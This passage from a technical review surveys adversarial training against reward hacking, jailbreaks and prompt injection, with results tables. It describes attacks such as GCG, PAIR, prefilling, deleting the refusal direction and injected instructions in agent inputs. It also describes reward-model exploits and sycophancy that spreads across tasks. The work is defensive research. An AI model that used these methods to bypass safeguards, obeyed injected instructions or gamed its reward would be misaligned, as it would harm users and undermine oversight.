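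Capping the reward would remove its heavy tail, but would also distort rewards that really are heavy-tailed, such as a stock trader's profit. A quantiliser's bound on hidden harm holds however heavy the tail is, but selecting high-scoring responses may not improve their quality. Kwa and colleagues also studied a policy that keeps only responses whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a heavy enough tail, the average quality of the responses kept falls back to the baseline average as the threshold rises.

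### Ensembles that share their mistakes

Another fixed safeguard is to score each response with several reward models. If their errors differ, the other models will not overrate a response that one of them scores too highly. Taking the lowest of five scores is a small version of the adversarial reward, with an uncertainty set of five functions. Other ensembles use the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement between the models.

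In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data, but on two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

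That diversity helped. In a summarisation task, with the average as the combined score, best-of-n sampling gave these win rates over the starting model, as judged by a larger reward model:

| What scores the responses | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3 |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3 |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0 |

Taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores. In RLHF, which moves the policy much further from its starting point, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while training still seemed to be making progress. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles of differently pretrained models.

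All members of the ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of the preferred answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which makes them harder to fault. No rule for combining the members' scores can correct an error they all make. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases like those in the data, but they can all make the same error on outputs far from the data, and training moves the policy toward such outputs.

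Pretraining five models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, including several output layers on one shared network, small trainable add-ons to a shared network, and a single model whose parameters are the average of several models' parameters. Earlier work found the add-ons more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. But ensemble members that share a network also share its pretraining, including the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues traced to pretraining.

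### Searching for the reward model's errors

Since 2025, several groups have reintroduced the adversarial search and trained reward models on the responses it finds. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores very low. Such a response is probably unlike anything in the data, and probably bad. Their method, Adv-RM, then adds about 1,000 new comparisons in which an ordinary response beats the adversarial one, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

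They attacked three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third, with 340 billion parameters, to text without punctuation. Human judges found that the attacks produced bad responses with high scores in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. When a Llama model with 405 billion parameters was the judge, the second rate was only 24%, so the measured success of an attack depends on the judge.

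Bukharin and colleagues also explain why a fixed penalty on disagreement is imprecise. The disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among adversarial ones. Disagreement is thus a good sign of low quality when it is extreme, and mostly noise otherwise. A fixed penalty applies to all responses, while Adv-RM uses only the extreme cases.

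With Adv-RM's reward models, RLHF kept improving an 8-billion-parameter model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary ones. Training was also steadier than with ensembles or with RRM, a static method that adds comparisons with responses taken from other prompts. RRM still performed strongly. In a test with a known true reward, the best policy reached with Adv-RM was only slightly better than the alternatives, so a developer who stops ordinary training at the right moment loses little. That moment is hard to recognise when the true reward is unknown.

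The search triples the compute, from 224 A100 GPU-hours for ordinary RLHF to 672 for two rounds of Adv-RM. It also misses any error that both reward models share, just as an ensemble misses errors shared by all its members. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made results worse, probably because the attacks were too alike.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) goes further and concludes that a sufficiently pessimistic reward makes the KL penalty unnecessary. It names instability as the main challenge, since the policy must adapt to a reward model that changes during training. The paper simplifies the game by replacing the trained policy with rejection sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the best. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) keeps the KL penalty and combines several kinds of adversarial training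 for the reward model. Policies trained with the resulting reward model tended to drift less from the original model. In one comparison, a language-model judge preferred the trained policy on 57.7% of prompts and the original on 37.3%. Stronger adversarial training gave no significant improvement over a medium amount.

A trained detector can also replace the adversarial search. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and an auditor to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During RLHF, the trained auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Exploits also spread across domains, as a policy that had learned to game coding tasks became more sycophantic even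 though it had not been rewarded for flattery.

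## Language models: searched, fixed and random perturbations of internal states

After a language model is trained, users who want a harmful answer can reword a request, or add text to it, until the model stops refusing. Training directly against these attacks requires a search over text at every update. Most researchers avoid this by searching over the model's internal states instead, and some replace the search with a fixed direction, a fixed penalty or random noise.

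### Why text is slow to search

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used automated attack, appends a string of tokens to a request and improves the string by swapping tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. A gradient step rarely lands on a real token, so the attack has to test candidate tokens to find the best one. R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, takes five attack steps per example and runs the model on 513 strings at each step.

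An attacker can shift embeddings, or the activations that later layers compute from them, slightly in any direction, as with pixels. But the shifted values usually don't correspond to any text, so training on them helps only if resistance to small internal shifts carries over to real prompts.

### Searching the embeddings

In continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, each example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. The inner loop adds a vector δ to each token's embedding and takes ten steps of the form

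$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

where α is the step size and p_θ is the probability that the model gives a reply. The steps make the harmful reply more likely. No token's vector may be longer than ε, which was 5% of the average embedding's length for Mistral 7B and 7.5% for Zephyr 7B. Apart from weights, the outer loop then minimises

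$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

Under attack, the first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The third trains the model to give a helpful answer y_u to an ordinary request x_u. The second term tended to dominate, and the model then stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues capped that term and used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. Their variant CAPO needs no ordinary examples, because its loss keeps the model close to a frozen copy of the original.

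The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Model | Training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5 | 10 | 99 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100 |
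| Phi-3 Mini | None | 25 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | CAT | 5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3 Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 90 |

On Zephyr, CAT achieved about 93% of R2D2's benefit against GCG, the attack that R2D2 trains on, and did much better than R2D2 against PAIR. (The paper's text gives R2D2's PAIR rate as 40%, but CAT still does better at that rate.) A full CAT run needed about 1/700 as many forward and backward passes as R2D2, and a full CAPO run about 1/300. But CAT barely helped Mistral against PAIR, and it made Phi-3 refuse about a third of harmless requests. Embedding perturbations also failed to protect models against prompt injection in the SecPO study.

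The search was essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. It fell by 62.5 points with one attack step and by 52.5 with ten. One-step training therefore didn't collapse as it often does on images, though the experiment covered only one small model and one attack.

GCG and PAIR both search against the finished model. A stronger published attack, run with its standard settings, always broke the original Phi-3 but never the versions trained with CAT and CAPO. An embedding attack with no size limit broke every model, as it should if the gradients are still informative. Loss under the embedding attack correlated with loss under GCG at 0.99, but the reported significance level implies only four data points.

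### Searching the hidden layers

Deeper layers may represent what a request means more than how it is worded, so Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, searched for adversarial perturbations there. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. To defend against jailbreaks, the adversary adds vectors at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 simultaneously, only at the positions of the prompt. Projected gradient descent adjusts the vectors to make a harmful reply likely and a refusal unlikely. Sheshadri and colleagues chose a separate limit on the vector's Euclidean length for each layer by trial. The model then trains to refuse with the vectors in place, and to behave normally on ordinary requests without them.

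The table shows success rates on Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The last row combines LAT with an embedding adversary like CAT's.

| Training | PAIR (%) | Prefilling (%) | GCG (%) | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 0 |
| Refusal training, no perturbation | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 1 |
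| Refusal training with LAT | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 9 |

Plain refusal training, a static baseline, recovered 84% of LAT's benefit against both prefilling and GCG. Against PAIR, refusal training made the model worse, so the search mattered most when the attacker reworded the request. These rates depend heavily on the grader. Another grader counted 54% of PAIR attacks on the original model as successful, compared with 8.9% here.

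LAT lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, it needed about 1/700 as many passes and about 1/36 as many GPU-hours as R2D2.

A search can also expose failures that no training example contains. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five models without knowing the secret phrase that switches off each model's safety training. DPO alone mostly failed. In one model, it raised the average safety score of replies to prompts containing the phrase from −10.1 to −4.3, while DPO with LAT raised it to 2.5. But LAT was hard to tune, and the results depended on the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

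### Deleting one direction

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. To estimate it at layer l, a developer subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, both taken at the last token of the request:

$$r^{(l)} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{harmful}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x\ \text{harmless}} h^{(l)}(x)$$

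If r̂ is this vector scaled to length 1, then r̂·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. Deleting the direction replaces h with

$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r + m\,\hat r$$

where m is the average of r̂·h over harmless requests. Along this one direction, a harmful request then looks like an average harmless one.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReFAT, which trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is missing. ReFAT deletes the direction from the last three quarters of the layers on half of the harmful examples, omitting the m term to save time. It re-estimates the direction every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It runs no inner search and adds an average of half a forward pass per example.

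#### Is it the worst perturbation?

Yu and colleagues measured how four kinds of successful attack moved the activations of three models. In all but the earliest layers, the average shift pointed partly against the refusal direction, far more than chance would explain. When they restored the activations along that direction to their values without the attack, all four attacks largely stopped working. This is good evidence that attacks on ordinary models work by suppressing the refusal direction.

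The evidence that deleting the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation is much weaker. Yu and colleagues ranked the refusal direction against 99 random directions of the same length by how much each favoured a harmful reply over a refusal. Refusal directions estimated in the last few layers ranked close to the worst of the set. But random directions are a weak baseline. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3 8B, the best of 99 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the worst possible direction. The refusal direction could therefore outrank all 99 and still be far from the worst possible. The ranking did not include a perturbation found by search, which would have tested this.

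#### Results against searched perturbations

The comparison of finished models is more convincing. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with attack success rates on 400 harmful requests. The safe requests come from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Direction deleted (%) | Safe requests answered (%) | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
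| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 | 0 / 0 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 90.2 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT achieved 0.90 times the benefit of CAT, the full adversary, against GCG and 1.33 times against PAIR, using about a ninth as many passes. The corresponding figures were 1.08 and 2.00 on Mistral 7B, and 1.07 and 1.26 on Gemma 7B. When compared with LAT instead, ReFAT achieved 0.77 times the benefit against GCG on Llama 3. General ability hardly changed, and ReFAT models refused at most 6 of 5,700 exam questions.

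The comparison favours ReFAT somewhat. Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT's layers and deletion rate but used the default settings for CAT and R2D2, and for LAT they tested only a model released by its developers. ReFAT's training data also included 150 XSTest questions, separate from the 100 used for testing.

GCG and PAIR searched for new attacks against each trained model, so the test was adaptive. The low success rate for deleting the direction is less informative, because ReFAT trains on that perturbation. GCG still succeeded in some cases by making the model use Italian or slang, which are very different from the English instructions used to estimate the direction.

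### When the direction goes out of date

Small samples of prompts seem to be enough to estimate a refusal direction well. *AnchorRep* (2026) recomputed the direction for Llama 3 8B from different random prompts, and the estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.995. The similarity stayed at 0.94 or higher when the number and wording of the prompts were varied separately.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change the layer where the refusal direction is found, but the old direction can still be useful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, a 2026 paper, examined a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data. Adding the original model's refusal direction at the new layer cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 31% to 4%.

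Adversarial fine-tuning can change how a model represents refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues studied an earlier form of LAT on Llama 2 7B, in which the adversary does not aim for a particular harmful reply. LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over many. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. After they deleted each model's refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and a model trained on embedding attacks 38.1%. Chance could explain the gap between LAT and the original, but LAT gave no protection against this attack.

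Training a model to refuse with one direction deleted can lead it to develop another direction for refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. In each round, it finds a direction whose deletion stops the current model from refusing, then trains the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones deleted. This brings back a search against the current model, but only once per round instead of once per example.

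A fixed direction can still be enough for training. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), deletes the refusal direction at random layers and token positions and trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening. On Llama 3 8B, a single fixed direction gave a better balance of robustness and general ability than recomputing the direction during training or using a separate one for each layer. Deleting it too often made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The random layers and harmful openings may have supplied variety that recomputing the direction would otherwise provide, but the experiment does not settle this.

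A developer can check whether a direction is out of date by estimating a new one at each checkpoint. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the cosine between the original and new directions, then deletes the new one to see how much refusal depends on it. Cosine alone isn't enough because the two directions can be similar even if refusal no longer depends on either.

The training data partly determine how easily deleting one direction can disable refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, traced the concentrated refusal direction to training refusals that all begin in similar ways. Training on more varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made deletion less effective. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models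 refuse and found distinct directions with a large shared part. Deleting a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly, so one direction can cover much of the behaviour if the prompts used to estimate it are varied.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. Their method has no adversary and does not train the model to write a refusal. It runs harmful text x_h through the model being trained and through a frozen copy of the original, and penalises any similarity between their activations, h and h₀. On harmless text x_b, it penalises any difference:

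$$c_1\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_h),\,h_0(x_h))\big) \;+\; c_2\,\|h(x_b)-h_0(x_b)\|$$

The weights c₁ and c₂ change during training. The aim is to disrupt the internal states that harmful answers depend on, whatever prompt led to them. This works only if new attacks produce states similar to those produced by the training text.

The original evaluation of circuit breakers reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for embedding attacks on two models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) raised both to 100% with three simple changes to the attack. The original attack had been very sensitive to its learning rate, and the new version also collected 20 replies per request during the search instead of relying on one. The first test had therefore greatly overstated the models' resistance to embedding attacks. An outsider cannot edit the embeddings of a closed model, though, and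 these results don't show that text attacks would succeed as often.

In October 2026, *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) tested text attacks on released versions of Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful requests. Best-of-N makes many random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters. For the varied rewrites, a diffusion language model wrote 1,024 prompts per request in advance. "Any attack" also counts repeated tries of the plain request.

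| Model | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Best-of-N (%) | Varied rewrites (%) | Any attack (%) | Safe requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 70 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 80.0 |
| LAT | 11 | 56 | 0 | 92 | 96 | 52.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 48 | 59 | 92 | 98 | 79.2 |

Circuit breakers, which are trained without an inner loop, did better than LAT against GCG and PAIR and hardly increased refusals of safe requests. LAT did far better against random changes to the text. Neither gave much protection when the attacker could choose among all the methods. The varied rewrites caused most of the failures, although nobody had adapted them to either defence. A search confined to small shifts around known requests can therefore miss the same request worded differently. Akhondzadeh and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but they ran the same attacks on every model.

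LAT models also refuse safe requests much more often here than in earlier tests. Yu and colleagues found that a released LAT model answered 98% of their XSTest questions. Part of the gap comes from the judges, since the original model's score also fell, from 97.2% to 80%. In the newer test, 115 of the LAT model's 117 refusals were indirect, without a flat "no". Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their model complied with 99.8% of benign requests, but they counted refusals by matching stock phrases, which can miss indirect ones.

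### Random noise

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT), which uses random noise instead of a search, in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They first used noise as an attack, adding it to one layer as the model generated each token. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, noise in at least one layer produced a harmful reply for 96 of 100 requests. Noise in the most vulnerable layer alone did so for 41%, and replacing the noise with one gradient step raised that to 82%.

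Random noise usually does little damage in high-dimensional spaces, but Gu and colleagues used very strong noise. It had the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it was added to, and therefore the same length. By comparison, CAT's perturbations on Mistral and Zephyr were at most 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding's length.

LAPT adds fresh noise of this kind at layers where the noise attack had succeeded, and trains the model for 20 steps to give its original safe reply. Gu and colleagues then average the new weights with the old ones, giving the old weights enough influence to keep the model's score on a common-sense test within 5 points of the original.

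The table shows results for three instruction-tuned models. The noise column averages the success rates at the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours. The last column gives the rate of harmful replies to plain requests from HEx-PHI, a separate test set.

| Model | Noise attack, before → after (%) | Plain requests, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57 → 22 | 19.7 → 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29 → 9 | 62.8 → 15.7 |
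| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 28 | 37.1 → 33.4 |

The Llama 3.1 model improved least, perhaps because the averaging kept only a tenth of its weight change. The grader is another source of error, since its labels matched human labels on only 79 of 100 replies.

Gu and colleagues compared LAPT only with untrained models, not with a model fine-tuned on the same safe replies without noise, so it is unclear how much the noise contributed. They also did not run their gradient attack, GCG or PAIR against the trained models, or measure refusals of harmless requests. The results show that training on noise can protect against similar noise, but not how much of LAT's benefit it recovers.

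## Stored attacks against attacks regenerated during training

An attacker who can't reach a model's internal states has to use text. Developers can also train on attack text, and they can save it and reuse it on another model, unlike a perturbation of internal states. They then search for attacks only once, or use a template instead of searching. But a saved attack targets the model as it was during the search, and training keeps changing the model.

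Research on prompt injection has produced some of the clearest evidence on what is lost by training on stored attacks instead of regenerating them during training. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in outside text that an AI agent reads, and succeeds if the agent carries it out. Unlike in a jailbreak, the attacker is not the user.

### Training on template injections

A model can ignore instructions in untrusted text only if it can distinguish that text from the rest of its input. Developers therefore put outside text in a separate, labelled part of the input, and the software that assembles the input stops that text from passing as a user message. They then train the model to use the labelled part as information without following any instructions in it.

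*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) built its training data without searching for attacks. It started with a public collection of tasks, each with an instruction and some text to apply it to. An instruction from another task, picked at random, was then added to each task's text. For example, the user asks for a recipe, the text names a dish, and the added instruction asks about the origins of yoga. In 90% of the examples, the added instruction simply comes before or after the text. In the rest, a fake answer to the user's request comes before the added instruction, as if the model had already responded.

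The original model, π₀, writes both of the responses used in training. The preferred response, y_w, is its answer to the user's task without the injection. The rejected response, y_l, is its answer to the inserted instruction alone. If x′ is the input with the injection, training minimises the DPO loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x')}{\pi_0(y_w|x')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x')}{\pi_0(y_l|x')}\Big)$$

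which falls as the trained model π_θ favours y_w over y_l more strongly than the original model did.

A model can learn the wrong lesson from any pattern in a stored set of attacks. When the injection always came last in the training examples, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters learned to ignore the last instruction, even if the user had written it. It completed only 15.5% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking. Moving half of the simple injections to the start of the text raised this to 84.5%, and attacks in fixed tests still succeeded about as rarely.

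Security also depends on who writes the training responses. On SEP, a set of 9,160 tasks with injections, fixed attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time when the model had written its own training responses and 36.2% when GPT-5 had written them. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between GPT-5's style and the model's own, because training then optimizes for matching GPT-5's style at the expense of security.

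### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

*SecPO*, published by Chen and colleagues in October 2026, compares these template injections with injections regenerated during training. The regenerated injections were found with a version of PAIR that made 240 tries per example against the current model.

Their fixed test tries six templates on every SEP task and counts a failure if any of them works. They also ran three adaptive attacks on 1,024 of the tasks, none of which they had used in training. One is a genetic search from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which keeps several groups of candidate injections and has a language model write new ones based on the best. Another, TAP, explores a tree of rewordings. Both get up to 800 tries per task. The third, PISmith, trains a separate attacker model against each defended model, then gives it ten tries per task.

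The table shows the success rates on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training attacks and loss | Fixed test (%) | Genetic (%) | TAP (%) | PISmith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Templates, DPO | 1.8 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Regenerated, DPO | 2.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Regenerated, SecPO loss | 1.4 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

When both were used with the DPO loss, template data gave 15% of the benefit of regenerated attacks under the genetic search ((100 − 89.1)/(100 − 29.2) = 0.15), 23% under TAP and 5% under PISmith. On the fixed test it gave 101%, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that regenerating attacks was a waste of computing. The test's templates closely resemble the training templates, so a model can pass by recognising the pattern.

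Counting successful attacks also takes some care. Each SEP injection has a word that should appear in the output only if the model followed the injection. Chen and colleagues found that checking for this word was unreliable, partly because it can appear inside a longer one, so they counted a success only if the word appeared and all nine votes from three language models agreed that the attack had worked. On 1,024 outputs that they labelled by hand, the word check alone produced 67 false alarms and the combined check produced none.

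Defences added around a model are similarly vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Chen and colleagues collected results from *The Attacker Moves Second* for four such defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, including injection detectors and a method that marks untrusted text. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 89% to 99% of 80 agent tasks.

Chen and colleagues also tried a search that took less compute, which optimised ten extra embeddings inside each injection instead of its wording. Across six versions, attack success on the fixed test ranged from 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for templates, and one version cut accuracy on a set of exam questions from 46.7% to 25.9%. The loss of accuracy is a good reason to reject that version, but the success rates are weaker evidence, because templates also did slightly better than regenerated attacks on the same test with the DPO loss.

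### Changing what the loss compares with

The DPO loss has a drawback that better attacks don't fix. It implicitly includes a KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original model on each training input. These inputs contain injections, which the original model usually obeys, so the penalty pulls the trained model back towards the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

Ideally, a model would respond to an input with an injection exactly as the original model responds to the same input without it. Nobody has such a model, but its response probabilities on the training examples are available, because the developer has the clean version of every input. The SecPO loss uses them as the reference:

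$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x')}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x')}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

The only change is that the two denominators use the clean input x instead of x′. For any single example, the gradient points in the same direction as with DPO, and only its size differs. That size is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the whole expression inside σ.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the original model's log-probability for the rejected response is 40 higher than for the preferred one under attack, but 60 lower on the clean input. With DPO, σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and falls below 0.01 by the time the trained model's log-probability for the preferred response is 10 higher than for the rejected one, so learning from this example almost stops. With SecPO, σ(−m) is still above 0.99 at that point and doesn't fall below 0.01 until the gap reaches about 106. SecPO therefore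 adds the most weight to examples where the injection changed the original model's preference the most.

Chen and colleagues saw this difference in training. On the same template data, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the rejected response to about −400, and SecPO to about −700. They also proved that their loss is equivalent to maximising a reward with a penalty for departing from the ideal model. The proof assumes that preferences are random and follow the Bradley-Terry model, but in their data the response to the user's task is always preferred.

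The new loss also helped on fixed agent tests when training used only template attacks. On Qwen 3.6 27B, a larger model, it lowered the attack success rate from 2.2% to 0.7% on AgentDojo and from 4.8% to 1.1% on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change their plans in response to what they read. Chen and colleagues did not test the model trained with the new loss and template attacks against the genetic search, TAP or PISmith. The improvement from 29.2% to 12.3% on Llama therefore measures what the loss adds to training with regenerated attacks, and its value against those three methods without regenerated attacks is uncertain.

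Neither change made the models noticeably less useful. Llama's average score on six tests of ordinary ability was 46.9% before training, 47.1% with regenerated attacks and DPO, and 47.5% with the new loss.

### Reusing the attacks on a larger model

Chen and colleagues saved one optimised injection for each of the 19,157 examples in the Llama run, keeping the best attempt even if it had failed. Each update used 256 examples, so the run took about 75 updates. After the thirtieth, the search rarely found an injection that worked, so roughly 60% of the saved injections come from searches against a model that was already hard to attack.

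They trained Qwen on this set without searching for new injections. The responses in the training pairs came from Qwen, but the injections were still the ones optimised against Llama.

| Training attacks and loss | Fixed test (%) | Genetic (%) | TAP (%) | PISmith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Templates, DPO | 2.9 | 93.7 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| Reused, DPO | 5.5 | 60.9 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
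| Reused, SecPO loss | 1.8 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 |

The fixed test again ranked the two DPO models in the wrong order, this time by a wider margin. With DPO, reused attacks lowered the genetic search's success rate by 39 points on Qwen, while regenerated attacks lowered it by 71 on Llama. With the new loss, the drops were 87 points for reused attacks and 88 for regenerated ones. The new loss may therefore offset most of the disadvantage of reusing attacks, but the two runs also differed in model family, size and training settings. Chen and colleagues did not train either model both ways, so their results can't show how much of the benefit reused attacks recover.

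The Qwen run took less than a fifth of the Llama run's processor time, even without counting the commercial models that proposed and judged the injections.

A separate experiment shows how much the quality of a stored set matters. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen twice with SecOPD, another recipe for resisting prompt injection, designed for models that reason before answering. They changed only the injections. Replacing the original, unoptimised set with an optimised one reduced the genetic search's success rate from 86.7% of tasks to 34.4%, and PISmith's from 9.0% to 0.4%. Neither run searched for attacks during training, so the whole difference came from a search done beforehand.

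The protection carried over to agent tasks, although the training data contained none. On 80 AgentDojo cases, the genetic search succeeded 81.3% of the time against the original Qwen, 78.8% against the template-trained model, and 8.8% against the model trained on reused attacks with the new loss. With so few cases, the last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. Successful attacks on that model also cost more, averaging $34.90 each compared with $5.92 for the template-trained model.

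Fixed tests can reveal weaknesses if their attacks are strong and unlike the training data. DTaP has 1,838 usable cases with ready-made injections, in settings from medicine to customer service. Template training lowered the attack success rate only from 50.8% to 45.9%, while training on reused attacks with the new loss lowered it to 7.6%. In 75 of the 140 remaining failures, the agent followed the injected instruction and also completed the user's task. These injections often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step, such as creating an extra file that the tests supposedly required.

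Adaptive testing no longer needs a large budget. Chen and colleagues released a version of the genetic search that uses cheaper models and costs less than $200 to run on all 80 AgentDojo cases, even if every attack fails and uses all its tries.

### Old and new attacks on the same model

*MIXAT* (2025) makes the same-model comparison with jailbreaks. Its method, MixAT, first rewords a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion techniques. It then searches for a small shift in the embeddings of the reworded request, as in continuous adversarial training (CAT). By default, half the batches use reworded requests and half use plain ones.

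In a stored version, every training attack came from the original model. The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one of seven attack methods succeeded.

| Model | No training (%) | Stored attacks (%) | Regenerated attacks (%) | Share of benefit recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 | 25 | 15 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0.54 |

The gap is only four requests on Zephyr, which could be chance, but twelve on Llama, which is unlikely to be. PAIR alone succeeded against the Llama model on 30% of requests after training on stored attacks and 2.5% after training on regenerated ones. Part of this gap reflects greater caution in the model trained on regenerated attacks, which answered 40% of safe but dangerous-sounding questions, compared with 56% for the model trained on stored attacks. The two Zephyr models answered such questions at almost the same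 rate.

Old attacks are also a poor test of a new model. When *MIXAT* tested a CAT-trained version of Zephyr, PAIR prompts written against the original model succeeded on 15% of requests, while new PAIR prompts written against the CAT-trained version succeeded on 55%. Even adaptive tests vary from run to run. Three runs of the attacks on another CAT-trained Zephyr gave combined success rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, so a small difference between two defences may disappear in a repeat test.

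### Poor coverage and weak search

A stored attack can fail to represent the worst case for two reasons. The developer may have started from too few kinds of prompt, or may not have found the most damaging change to each one. Write R for the true worst-case risk, which averages the highest loss over the distribution q of prompts that the model could face. Training instead uses n stored prompts x_i, each with a change δ̂_i that a search has found. The gap between the two is

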